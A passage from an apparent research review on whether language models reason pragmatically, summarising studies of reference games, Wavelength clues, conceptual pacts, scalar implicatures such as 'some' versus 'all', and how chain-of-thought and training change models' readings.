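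Jian and Siddharth compared these scores with those of an RSA speaker that prefers short descriptions. With a rationality parameter of 1, its score is

score = L(target | description) / length

where L is the probability that a literal listener picks the target. Suppose the target is a red fan, none of the other pieces is a fan, and two of them are red. Counting length in words and leaving out articles, "fan" scores 1. "Red fan" also identifies the target, but it scores 1/2 because it is twice as long. "Red thing" leaves three possibilities, so it scores 1/3 divided by 2, or 1/6.

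The table gives the average correlation between the two sets of scores within a game. The linear correlation, unlike the rank correlation, accounts for the size of the scores.

| Descriptions compared | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Made by rule | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| The model's own | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| All together | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The correlation of 0.74 across all descriptions seems to come mainly from the difference between the two groups, since both the model and the RSA speaker tended to rank the model's own descriptions above those made by rule. Shoe size and vocabulary would be correlated in a similar way in a mixed group of toddlers and adults, even if they were unrelated among the adults. Among the model's own descriptions, the ones it might actually have produced, its ranking was almost unrelated to the RSA ranking. The model also tended to favour full descriptions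 over shorter ones that would have identified the target, although it was prompted to use few words.

Jian and Siddharth concluded that there was no clear evidence that the model is a good pragmatic speaker. This is reasonable, but their results are also only weak evidence that it ignores the listener. The model's top-ranked descriptions may all have been fairly good, and correlations tend to be low among items of similar quality. The model's scores also depend on phrasing. It might score "a small green desk" much higher than "a tiny green table", while the RSA speaker treats the two as equal. Finally, the study compared the model with a formula that people don't always follow either.

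### The same game for people and models

In *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) wrote 100 reference games entirely in words so that people and models could receive the same text. They recruited 302 native English speakers to provide the human data. One game had a blue triangle with spades, a blue circle with stripes and a blue triangle with stripes. The target was the circle, and the speaker could say "spades", "stripes", "circle" or "triangle". "Stripes" also describes one of the triangles, so a helpful speaker says "circle".

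As in the earlier example of the blue circle, the simplest RSA speaker would choose "circle" two-thirds of the time. People were more reliable. The values Franke and colleagues fitted to the data imply that people chose the identifying word about 83% of the time, a true but ambiguous word 13% of the time and a false word 4% of the time.

The researchers then used GPT-3.5, as available in August 2023, to score the same words. Its preferences as a speaker could be made to match the human choices when averaged over all the games, but not in individual games. In some games GPT-3.5 clearly favoured a wrong word, while people showed no corresponding difficulty. Six Llama 2 models also failed to match people game by game.

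An average can hide this. Suppose people choose the right word 83% of the time in every game, while a model always chooses it in 83 games out of 100 and never in the other 17. Both average 83%, but in those 17 games something other than the usefulness of the words must be deciding the model's choice. Franke and colleagues suspect details such as the order in which the prompt lists the options. They describe the models that match the averages as "right for the wrong reasons". These models are now old, but the problem affects any test that reports only an overall score.

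Written games also offer a shortcut, because a model could find the right answer by looking for a word in the target's description that occurs nowhere else in the list. In the list of objects above, "circle" occurs once, while "stripes" and "triangle" each occur twice. A model that repeated the most common words in the list would choose badly, so right answers are evidence against that form of retrieval. The shortcut does compare alternatives, but very mechanically, and it would not help a speaker who had to think of a word unaided.

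### Clues for a point on a scale

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses Wavelength, a game without this shortcut. The speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposite concepts, such as "hot" at 0 and "cold" at 100, and gives a clue to help the listener guess it. When the number on this scale was 70, the clue "early winter" led people to guess 76 on average.

The speaker has no list of words to choose from. In the version for language models, a clue can have at most five words and must not contain a number, a modifier such as "very" or "slightly", or a word from the scale or a synonym of one. The speaker therefore has to think of something that most people would place at the right point on the scale. "Iced coffee" and "refrigerator" are associated with cold, but a listener may place them too far along the scale.

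The researchers chose 50 pairs of concepts and two target numbers for each pair, which gave 100 problems. For each problem, five people each wrote a clue and the research team added a sixth. Fifteen people then guessed the number from each clue, and the researchers kept the clue that brought the average guesser closest to the target. Another 25 people guessed from the winning clue. In all, 708 people took part. The human clues are a demanding standard because each had beaten about five others in a test on real listeners.

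The language models, from 2024 and early 2025, gave clues either at once, which the researchers call direct prompting, or after a chain of thought. The researchers also added an RSA calculation to each of these methods. They collected 32 possible clues from the model and then used the same model as a listener, to estimate how likely each clue was to lead to the right number. A program combined the two probabilities:

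P(clue | number) ∝ P_speaker(clue | number) × P_listener(number | clue)

This is the speaker's rule from the beginning, with the model's own probability for the clue as the prior and a rationality parameter of 1. The invented figures below show its effect when the target is 70 on the scale from hot to cold.

| Clue | Model's probability as speaker | Probability that the listener guesses 70 | Product | Final probability |
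|---|---|---|---|---|
| "iced coffee" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.35 |
| "refrigerator" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| "early winter" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.47 |

"Early winter" was the least likely clue at first, but it becomes the most likely because the listener is much more likely to guess 70 from it.

The researchers tested the clues from one model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, on three kinds of listener. The table shows the average distance between the listener's guess and the target, so lower numbers are better.

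| Source of the clue | Qwen3 listening | Llama 3 (70 billion) listening | People listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 14.4 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Direct prompting with RSA | 7.7 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| Chain of thought | 12.3 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
| Chain of thought with RSA | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| Best human clue | 9.9 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

With human listeners, the RSA calculation reduced the error by 23% for direct prompting and 18% for chain-of-thought prompting. A chain of thought alone helped much less. When the researchers tested other models with Qwen3 as the listener, larger models usually gave better clues than smaller ones. RSA helped consistently, but a chain of thought did not always help.

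The best human clues still worked best for people. This gap may overstate the difference between people and models, because the human clues were chosen for how well they worked with human listeners. The researchers also collected only five human guesses for each model clue, compared with 40 for each human clue. An average of only five guesses is less stable, so it tends to fall farther from the target.

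### What the added calculation changes

Qwen3 supplied both the clues and the estimates of what a listener would guess, so the RSA calculation used no information from outside the model. Its success shows that the model had information about listeners that it did not fully use when it answered directly. For example, when the target was 60 on the scale from short to long, Qwen3's direct clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84. With RSA, the clue was "novella", and the average guess was 49. The human clue was "Hollywood movie", and the average guess was 59.

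If applying the RSA calculation to the model's direct answers improves its clues, that suggests the model gave the listener too little weight, but it does not show that the model ignored the listener. Suppose one clue is four times as likely as another to lead the listener to the target, and the two come to mind equally readily. A speaker that already follows the RSA rule will prefer the better clue by 4 to 1. Applying the calculation again raises the odds to 16 to 1, so the speaker's clues improve even though it considered the listener from the start.

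The calculation also adapts the clues to a particular listener. Adding RSA to direct prompting reduced the error by 6.7 points when the listener was Qwen3, by 5.3 when it was Llama 3 and by 3.6 when the listeners were people, so only about half of the gain on Qwen3 carried over to people. If Qwen3 had been the only listener, its RSA clues would have appeared better than the best human ones. A speaker can choose words that suit an imagined listener better than the real one, and a test that uses a model as the listener may not reveal this.

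The chain of thought might have served the same purpose as the RSA calculation. The researchers report that Qwen3 often considered a few alternatives before answering. In one case, the target was 70 on a scale from colourless to colourful. The model listed clues such as "sunset", "tropical fish" and "marigold", dismissed "neon" and "stained glass" as too colourful, and then answered "sunrise", which it had not listed. This text resembles a comparison of alternatives, but no comparison in it leads to "sunrise". It also covers far fewer clues than the 32 in the RSA calculation, which produced better clues when the researchers raised the number of candidates from 10 to 32.

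The researchers think their results support a middle position, in which models learn much of pragmatics from text but still benefit from explicit reasoning. Contextual probability could plausibly explain the learned part. For example, Qwen3 gave the clue "catchy song" for 70 on a scale from hard to remember to easy to remember. The clue fits the easy end so well that people guessed 88. Adding RSA changed the clue to "song lyric", with an average guess of 62. "Catchy song" could come from a strong association with the easy end of the scale, while "song lyric" is better adjusted to the number.

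The Wavelength study did not measure how common the clues were, so it is unclear whether RSA led the model to choose less common words. A game using the two scenes from the "forest" and "woods" example could test this with a pair of words whose frequencies are easy to count.

### Names that develop between partners

When two people play the game repeatedly, the speaker can draw on their shared history as well as the objects. Someone may begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange coloured dinosaur" and later say only "the dinosaur", because the partner now knows which shape that means. Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to refer to something. Overall word frequency can't explain the choice of name, because another pair may settle on a different one for the same shape.

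Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for conceptual pacts between two copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 that accepts images and text. They adapted a game in which 42 pairs of people had described tangrams, abstract shapes with no standard names. One partner describes a highlighted piece on a board of 20, the other has to find it, and they swap roles after each success. The models kept a record of earlier messages and boards. The guesser answered with the piece's two-letter label, which the speaker was not allowed to mention.

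The 45 pairs of models found the right piece in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people. People averaged 3.9 turns per successful round in the first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, while the models averaged 2.0 throughout. By the ninth of ten equal parts of a session, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the models still used about 90%. One human name for a piece was "the batman", while a typical description from GPT-5 was "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

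Partners who describe the same shapes will share some words by chance. To find out how much of the overlap depended on a shared history, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by combining a round from one real pair with a round from another. The two rounds concerned the same shape and came at a similar stage of the game. Both speakers had experience with the shape, but not with each other.

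In real human pairs, about a fifth of turns contained an expression that both partners used, and the odds of a turn containing one were almost seven times as high as in artificial pairs. Between copies of GPT-5, 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both real and artificial pairs. The models shared a vocabulary before exchanging any messages, and their history with a partner changed it little.

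The measure has a weakness: it counts any turn with at least one shared expression. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so nearly all of them would pass whether or not the partners had agreed on any names. On another measure, the amount of shared wording in each round, real pairs of models did somewhat better than artificial ones in the middle of the game. The difference was small, but it means the models may have been at least slightly sensitive to their shared history.

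It is also unclear how much a conceptual pact would have helped the models. Two copies of one model are likely to describe a shape in similar terms, and neither loses anything by reading a long message. The people spoke aloud and scored a point for each piece they found in a session of about 15 minutes, so they had some reason to be quick. The models also described each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people, because a session ended as soon as a speaker mentioned a label. But people shortened their descriptions the second time they described a piece, and the models hardly did.

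GPT-5 clearly chose words that served the immediate purpose, since its partner nearly always found the piece. By Grice's standard, however, it gave more information than the purpose required. The prompt included no instruction to be brief, so these results don't show whether GPT-5 could have used short names if told to.

### Shortening on request

In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 to try to reconcile two earlier studies that seemed to disagree about whether such models can develop efficient names. In one study, models that were told to be informative but concise kept writing long descriptions. In the other, models that were explicitly told to use fewer words in later rounds did so without losing accuracy.

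The new experiment used the same task for both kinds of prompt. Two copies of a model had to match 12 pictures of baskets from a set of 18 over five rounds. Baskets don't have individual names, and they are less likely than tangrams to remind people of something else, such as a dinosaur. Zeng and colleagues ran ten sessions for each combination of model and prompt.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
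| Words per round, told to be informative but concise | 1,251 | 710 |
| Words per round, told to shorten and reuse descriptions | about 465 | about 173 |
| Accuracy in the last round with the second prompt | 92.5% | 97.5% |

With the second prompt, GPT-5.5 used 59 words to describe all 12 baskets in the first round and 33 in the last, fewer than three words per basket. Its names included "tall cylinder" and "bunny red eye", and by the end it was reusing the same words every time. Choosing such names takes more than deleting words, because each name must still distinguish its basket from the others. In some of the less successful sessions, the models settled on names like "dark round basket", which could fit several pictures.

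The models could therefore use short names, but they did so only when the prompt spelled out the method. People playing such games usually work out for themselves that a partner who understood a long description last time will understand a shorter one now. The instruction to be concise gave the models a reason to shorten their descriptions, but they did so only slightly. Shortening on direct instruction is weaker evidence of pragmatic reasoning than shortening unprompted, because whoever wrote the prompt has already worked out what the situation calls for.

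However, the prompts also differed in their output formats, and the one that asked for concise descriptions encouraged the models to check that they understood each other and to rephrase when confused, which takes extra words. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference to the instruction about length.

### Training for success and brevity

A model's default behaviour also depends on what its training rewarded. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) changed the reward to see whether short names would appear without an instruction. They started from the pretrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In simulated games, one model described one of four pictures and another model guessed which one. Each picture came up five times per game, and both models could see the previous rounds.

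For every round, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener guessed from each. The researchers then trained the speaker to prefer the shortest successful description to any that was longer or led to a wrong guess. If the four descriptions have 12, 9, 5 and 2 words, and only the 2-word one misleads the listener, the training favours the 5-word description over the other three. The training compares descriptions only within a round, so it never directly rewards the speaker for using fewer words than in the previous round. The researchers also did not add any human conversations in which partners develop shared names.

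The trained speakers described new pictures to human listeners. Over a game with photographs, descriptions became up to 41% shorter and listeners' success increased by about 15%. With tangrams, descriptions became 29% shorter and success increased by 27%. At the last repetition of a picture, people responded faster to the trained speaker than to the other speakers they played with. The ordinary chat version of Gemma 3, tested on photographs, was successful but did not shorten its descriptions and kept introducing new words.

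The trained speaker shortened its descriptions selectively. In one game, two of the photographs showed kites, and the speaker settled on a name without the word "kites", which would not have helped the listener tell them apart. It also tended to drop words such as "the" and "of" before dropping nouns and adjectives, as people do in these games.

Neither part of the reward was sufficient alone. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, listeners did slightly better, but the descriptions were much longer and grew by another 7% during the game. Rewarding only brevity produced short descriptions, but a model listener guessed at close to chance level. This fits the results for GPT-5 and its successors. A model trained mainly to give answers that people rate highly may have learned to be clear, but that training does little to encourage saving the listener's time. Some people in the study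 didn't shorten their descriptions either.

As with the raters discussed earlier, who reward understanding, much of the weighing of alternatives happened during training. But the speaker could not have memorised names for photographs it had never seen. To leave out "kites", it had to respond to what the photographs had in common, whether or not it compared descriptions as it wrote.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, found that a reward can encourage brevity without counting words. They trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to describe one object in a picture. A second model, trained on recordings of people's eye movements, estimated where a listener would look after each word. In one version of the reward, Molmo received credit only for the words up to the point where the estimated gaze first reached the target, and for stopping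 there. If the estimated gaze first reached the target dog after "the brown dog", adding "lying beside the sofa" would earn no credit.

With rewards based on gaze, the average description fell from 15.4 words to 4.0, while human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%. Speakers trained with listeners that did not estimate gaze reached up to 86%, but their descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words on average. The extra words helped some listeners find the object, so the best length depends on how much a mistake matters compared with the extra reading time.

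## "Some" or "all": working out why a speaker chose the weaker word

A listener can also reason about why a speaker chose one word over another, such as "woods" over "forest". Linguists have studied this kind of inference most closely with "some" and "all". A teacher who says "Some students passed" usually conveys that not all did, although the sentence would still be literally true if everyone had passed. Linguists call this inference, from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, a scalar implicature. To reach it by pragmatic reasoning, a model has to consider the stronger word even though it isn't in the sentence.

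### From "some" to "not all"

Grice's maxim of Quantity explains the inference. "Some" literally means at least one and possibly all. "All" would have been just as short and more informative, so a cooperative teacher who knew that every student had passed would have said "all". The teacher said "some", so if the teacher knows all the results, at least one student must have failed.

The RSA model expresses this in numbers by adding a listener who reasons about the speaker. Suppose the listener starts out thinking it equally likely that all the students passed and that only some did. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that everyone passed, while one who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. If everyone passed, "all" therefore scores 1 and "some" scores 0.5, and a speaker with a rationality parameter of 1 says "some" a third of the time. If only some passed, "all"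 is false and the speaker always says "some". A listener who knows this and hears "some" calculates

P(not all | "some") = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75

With a rationality parameter of 2, the listener assigns a probability of 0.83 to "some but not all". The inference comes entirely from the alternative "all". If the model leaves it out, the speaker is equally likely to say "some" in both cases, and the probability stays at 0.5.

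The inference from "some" to "not all" also depends on what the speaker knows. A teacher who has marked half the exams and found no failures might say "Some students passed", and the listener should conclude nothing about the rest.

A model could connect "some" with "not all" without reasoning about why the speaker chose the weaker word. Writers who mention that some students passed often go on to discuss the ones who failed, and the probabilities a model learns for words in context would reflect this. A good test therefore keeps the word "some" and changes what the speaker knows. A model relying on a learned association would give the same answer each time, whereas a listener who reasons about the speaker would change their answer.

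### Strong and weak inferences

The strength of the inference varies between word pairs, which linguists call scalar diversity. "John ate some cookies" strongly suggests that he didn't eat them all, but "The coffee is warm" only weakly suggests that it isn't hot. A model that always denied the stronger word would match people's interpretation of the first sentence but not the second.

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six older models on 60 pairs of this kind. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, and three were versions of Qwen2 with up to 7 billion parameters. Cho used GPT-4o to help produce 100 sentences for each pair. One item has the sentence "The movie is good" and two possible conclusions, "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". A model's answer counts as pragmatic if it favours "not excellent".

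Cho measured this preference in several ways. One was to compare the probabilities of the two conclusions as continuations of the first sentence. Another was to ask the model about each conclusion separately and compare the probabilities of the answer "Yes". A third was to show the model both conclusions and ask it to pick 1 or 2.

The format had a large effect. The Qwen2 models rarely gave "not excellent" the higher probability as a continuation, but they picked it almost every time in several versions of the numbered choice. In eight of the nine combinations of Qwen2 model and prompt wording, the answers to the numbered choice also barely varied between word pairs. The correlations between continuation probabilities and prompted answers were weak, ranging from −0.15 to 0.27. Cho concluded that neither kind of measure reveals a stable pragmatic ability.

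Some of these differences may have little to do with pragmatics. In the prompts that Cho prints, "not excellent" is always option 1, so a model that always answered "1" would get a perfect score and show no scalar diversity. The continuation measure has the opposite problem. The extra word in "The movie is not excellent" tends to lower the sentence's probability, whatever the first sentence implies.

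It is also unclear whether the models varied across word pairs as people do. Cho ordered the pairs by how readily they trigger the inference and measured how steeply accuracy fell along that order, but reported no correlation with human rates. If the order came from each model's own answers, accuracy would fall automatically. The steepest slope, −2.37 for the largest Flan-T5, makes that a real possibility. If the unit is percentage points per pair, the limit for 60 pairs is −2.5, which a model reaches by getting the first 30 right every time and the other 30 wrong every time. The largest Flan-T5 is still a small model, and would be unlikely to come so close to that limit if the order came from people.

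### The effect of thinking

Some newer models let the user switch their chain of thought, or "thinking", on and off. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, used this to test whether more reasoning leads to more pragmatic readings. They compared each model's answers with and without thinking, or with more and less of it, so differences in training could not explain a change.

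In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the prompt asks whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers criticize Guy. "Yes" is the pragmatic answer and "no" the literal one. Other items use "or", which often implies "not both". Of 40 downloadable reasoning models, 30 became significantly more literal on "some", "or" or both with thinking enabled. Five showed no significant change, one became more literal only in the yes-or-no format, and four became more pragmatic.

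The table gives the change in the percentage of pragmatic answers for Qwen3, a family of models from 2025. Each figure comes from 300 items. The last two columns are for a differently worded question with three possible answers.

| Qwen3 model (billions of parameters) | "Some", yes or no | "Or", yes or no | "Some", three-way choice | "Or", three-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −49.8 | −53.0 | −9.9 | −11.9 |
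| 8 | −37.7 | −37.7 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| 14 | −22.6 | −15.9 | −11.4 | −2.4 |
| 30 | −35.7 | −40.9 | −12.8 | −11.8 |
| 32 | −55.6 | −52.7 | −38.0 | −19.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave the pragmatic answer to 38.8% of yes-or-no questions testing "some" when thinking was off, but to about 1% when it was on. GPT-5 also became more literal when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to high, by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 points on "or".

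Thinking made the models worse at only some kinds of implied meaning. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers, such as replying to "Do you want a new challenge?" with a complaint about being bored at work. The model also became slightly more likely to draw inferences such as "not excellent" from "good", though it still did so only about 10% of the time.

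### Flipped questions and three-way choices

A model that answered "no" more often after thinking would look more literal in the main test, even if its understanding of "some" had not changed. To check for this, Kou and colleagues flipped the question, asking whether the speaker's statement left it open that not all teenagers criticize Guy, so that "no" became the pragmatic answer.

With the flipped question, thinking still made Qwen3.5-9B, a later model in the family, 31.7 points more literal. It also made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 11.7 points more literal on "some". But it made Qwen3-8B 22.7 points more pragmatic, from near zero. Some of Qwen3-8B's large drop on the original question therefore seems to be a general shift towards answering "no".

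In the three-way choice, the model decides whether "not all" must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. Of the 24 models that took the full version of this test, 21 became more literal on at least one of the two words. A bias towards "no" can't explain this, because "no" isn't an option. But the model must also assume that the first sentence is true and judge whether the second one follows. The logically correct answer is that it may be true or false, so a model could choose this answer more often after thinking because it had become better at logic, even if it would still understand a speaker in the usual way. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that this version is no longer about what the speaker believes, and they use it only to check the yes-or-no results.

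The models that became more pragmatic on the original question also did not do so on every control. Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, moved towards the pragmatic answer on the original question but became 52.9 points more literal on the flipped one, so it was mostly saying "yes" more often. The same was true of an early openPangu model from Huawei. IBM's Granite-3.3 and a small Nemotron model from Nvidia became more pragmatic on both yes-or-no questions but more literal in the three-way choice. Without thinking, the Nemotron model had given the literal answer to every item, so it had little room to change except by becoming more pragmatic.

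Among the models available only through a company's service, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers became more pragmatic on the original question and more literal on the other two. Claude Opus 4.8's answers became slightly more pragmatic on both yes-or-no questions and did not clearly change in the three-way choice. The two DeepSeek-V4 models' answers also became more pragmatic on "some", by 8.9 and 16.9 points, but Kou and colleagues tested these models only with the original question.

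The most direct test of reasoning about the speaker used scenarios in which the speaker either had or had not checked every case. A panel of annotators judged 24 of these scenarios. They found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every case and found that the claim was true of all of them, and acceptable whenever the speaker had checked only part. Most of the models hardly distinguished the two situations. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic answers differed by only 4.2 percentage points between them.

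OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the exception, with a difference of 84.0 points at low reasoning effort and 62.5 at high effort. An association between "some" and "not all" cannot explain such a large difference, because the word was the same in both situations. The model may have compared what the speaker knew with what the speaker could have said. It may also have learned from similar stories that "some" is misleading when someone has checked everything, in which case it would still be relying on contextual probability.

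### Why more reasoning can give a more literal answer

To see when the answers changed, Kou and colleagues cut off each chain of thought after a certain number of tokens and made the model answer from what it had written so far. For "some", Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 35.8% of the time with no chain of thought, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after the full chain. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate did not rise early on but still fell later.

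Kou and colleagues describe this as first entertaining the implicature and then cancelling it. They found that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains of thought about "some" gave a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal one at the end. This figure probably exaggerates how often the model changed its reading, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough for a chain to count. A model that answers pragmatically about a third of the time will often do so at least once in several attempts. The average rise and fall is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the number of cuts.

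One plausible reason for the fall is that step-by-step writing about "some" resembles a logic lesson, where the word means "at least one". In a chain of thought about "Some elephants are mammals", a model called the sentence "technically correct" and then considered whether it was the most precise description. Text like this could make the literal answer more probable. However, words such as "technically" came before the change in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B chains that changed, and they were just as common in chains that didn't change, so the change doesn't depend on a few obvious phrases.

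What a model reasons about also affects how it reads "some". When Kou and colleagues began Qwen3.5-9B's chain of thought with a sentence about what the speaker intended to convey, the model read "some" pragmatically in 44.9% of cases, compared with 1.3% when it thought without this sentence and 39.7% when it did not think at all. An opening of the same length about careful reasoning raised the figure from 1.3% to only 11.5%. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B, where the sentence about intention raised the figure from 0% to 12.8%.

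Training probably contributes too. Before any post-training, Ai2's OLMo-3 interpreted "some" pragmatically in 75.6% of items when it answered without thinking. The figure was 39.7% after training on example chains of thought, but 78.2% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, which rewards correct answers. In Tülu 3, another Ai2 model, the figure fell from 46.2% to 14.1% after preference training. These comparisons show at which stage of training the change occurred, but not what in the training data caused it.

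A literal answer can also be reasonable. The item about Guy leaves out whether the speaker knows every teenager's opinion, so a cautious listener might not conclude that some teenagers don't criticize him. But if the models were cautious for this reason, they should have drawn the inference in scenarios where the speaker had checked everything, and most did not do so reliably.

Human results seem to go the other way, although researchers dispute them. In experiments that Kou and colleagues review, adults who rejected "Some elephants are mammals" took longer to answer than adults who accepted it, and time pressure made rejections less frequent. If the inference takes effort, more thinking should produce more of it. The alternative is that "some" brings "not all" to mind automatically and further thought can remove it. Kou and colleagues consider their results closer to the second theory, though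 their predictions from it were only partly correct. When they combined "some", "or" and modal verbs such as "might", Qwen3-14B showed almost no change.

For several models, the pragmatic reading of "some" was therefore most common when they had written little or no reasoning. We would expect this if the reading were a learned association, but a model could also compare "some" with "all" without writing the comparison down. The cuts show that the written reasoning affects the answer, but not that it reflects the model's real reasons.

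### Explaining a choice between two replies

Most choices of wording don't involve a scale like "some" and "all". *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALTPRAG, a dataset built from pairs of replies that have a similar meaning but a different effect. In one example, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up", or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the purpose of one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

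GPT-4o wrote the replies and a reference explanation for each. Three of the researchers checked the 1,298 results, kept the 650 that all three approved, and used each pair in both orders. GPT-4.1 then scored the tested models' explanations out of 10 by comparing them with the references. It also judged which of two models had given the better explanation.

The researchers tested models at three stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and after preference training. Pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored around 6, and models that had completed preference training generally scored 8 or more. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the explanation from the later stage.

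| Model (billions of parameters) | Fine-tuned over pretrained | Preference-trained over fine-tuned | Preference-trained over pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (7) | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 (13) | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2 (32) | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE (7, of which 1 active) | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Tülu 3 (8) | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Tülu 3 (70) | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Each stage improved the explanations except in the largest OLMo-2, whose pretrained version beat the fine-tuned one. Yu and colleagues concluded that models already have some pragmatic ability after pretraining and that later training adds to it. As further evidence, they gave pretrained OLMo-2 models an earlier yes-or-no test on indirect replies. The models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, while GPT-3, from 2020, had scored 57.7%.

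The ALTPRAG scores measure how closely an explanation matches what an OpenAI model would write, as judged by another OpenAI model. Preference training may raise the scores partly by making the answers clearer and more polished. Yu and colleagues compared the judge with two trained people. Its scores correlated with theirs at about 0.85 for pretrained and fine-tuned models and 0.65 for preference-trained ones, so the people largely agreed with the judge about which explanations were good. But the references are still the standard for a correct account of the speaker's purpose, and the researchers kept only examples that GPT-4o had explained well.

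A good explanation also doesn't show that a model would consider these effects when choosing its own reply. Books and websites often explain that a joke can be friendly or that a plain answer sounds sincere, and a model can repeat them. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 allows a comparison because Kou and colleagues tested the same training stages. Preference training improved its explanations in 68% of comparisons but made it much less likely to read "some" as "not all". Explaining what a speaker implies is evidently a separate ability from drawing the inference.

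### Programs that write out the alternatives

ALTPRAG gives the model both replies, but a listener in a conversation hears only one and has to think of the other. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, built programs that carry out this step explicitly. In their framework, SAGE, a language model generates possible wordings or interpretations and answers questions about them, while fixed rules determine how the program uses the results. The researchers did not test "some" and "all", but they tested similar inferences from what a speaker could have said.

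Listeners draw one kind of inference from unusual wording. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, perhaps a shooting. "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests that he did so indirectly, because otherwise the speaker would have said "killed".

The program receives the sentence and two possible situations, one typical and one atypical. It asks the language model for three natural descriptions of each situation, and rules out a situation if any of its descriptions is simpler than the speaker's sentence. Suppose the sentence is "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The model would probably describe a shooting as "Black Bart killed the sheriff", which is simpler, so the program would reject the shooting. If Black Bart had loosened the sheriff's saddle, a natural description would have to mention the saddle and might be no simpler than the original, in which case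 the program would keep that situation. If both situations remain, it chooses the more likely one.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this on 15 stories, using GPT-3.5 from 2023. When they asked GPT-3.5 directly what the speaker meant, it nearly always chose the typical situation, even for the unusual wording. The program chose the expected situation about 80% of the time for both ordinary and unusual wording. It did worse on ordinary wording than asking directly, which almost never failed there.

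GPT-3.5 could therefore supply suitable alternatives but did not use them when it answered directly, much like the Qwen3 speaker, whose clues improved when an RSA calculation was added. Human raters found the generated wordings about as natural as those the researchers had written for the same situations. The comparison of complexity was less reliable because its results depended on the exact prompt, which the researchers had adjusted during development.

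They then tried a wider range of implicatures and compared the results with human answers. In one story, someone asks how Alex's performance at a talent show went and is told only "Alex sang a song". This is close to a scalar implicature, since a speaker who had enjoyed the performance would have said something stronger. The program checks the reply against a list of Grice's maxims, picks the most plausible violation and generates four explanations for it. It then matches each explanation to one of four multiple-choice answers and chooses the answer matched most often.

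The researchers collected answers from 285 people on 24 stories, each with five versions of the reply, and added 20 stories from an earlier study. They ran the program with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Overall, the odds of choosing the intended interpretation were about twice as high with the program as with a direct question, and the program's answers matched the distribution of human answers much better. The better match may come partly from how the researchers sampled the models. They set the GPT models to give nearly the same answer every time, which fits the human distribution badly wherever people disagree.

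The improvement apparently came more from considering several things the speaker could have meant than from working out which of Grice's maxims the speaker broke. When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the maxims and kept only the step that generates several interpretations, the odds were still about 1.75 times those of a direct question. Replacing the maxims with irrelevant statements, such as that the reply is "relevant to building a house", gave a ratio of about 1.7. In a separate check, GPT-3.5 labelled almost every reply as violating almost every maxim, while people reported far fewer violations.

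The benefit also depended on the language model. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, the program matched the human answers better than asking the model directly did, but with GPT-4o the two methods did about equally well. GPT-4o may compare interpretations internally, or it may have learned how people usually understand replies like "Alex sang a song".

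## "Chairman" or "chairperson": a model's usage and its stated reasons

A model asked why it wrote "chairperson" instead of "chairman" will usually give a sensible reason, such as that "chairperson" includes women. If such reasons were reliable, they would be the easiest way to find out whether the model had considered its reader. The two words name the same job, but the choice between them conveys an attitude. Americans, for example, tend to associate gender-neutral titles with progressive politics. People also have explicit principles about these words, so researchers can compare those principles with usage.

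### Measuring the neutral word's share

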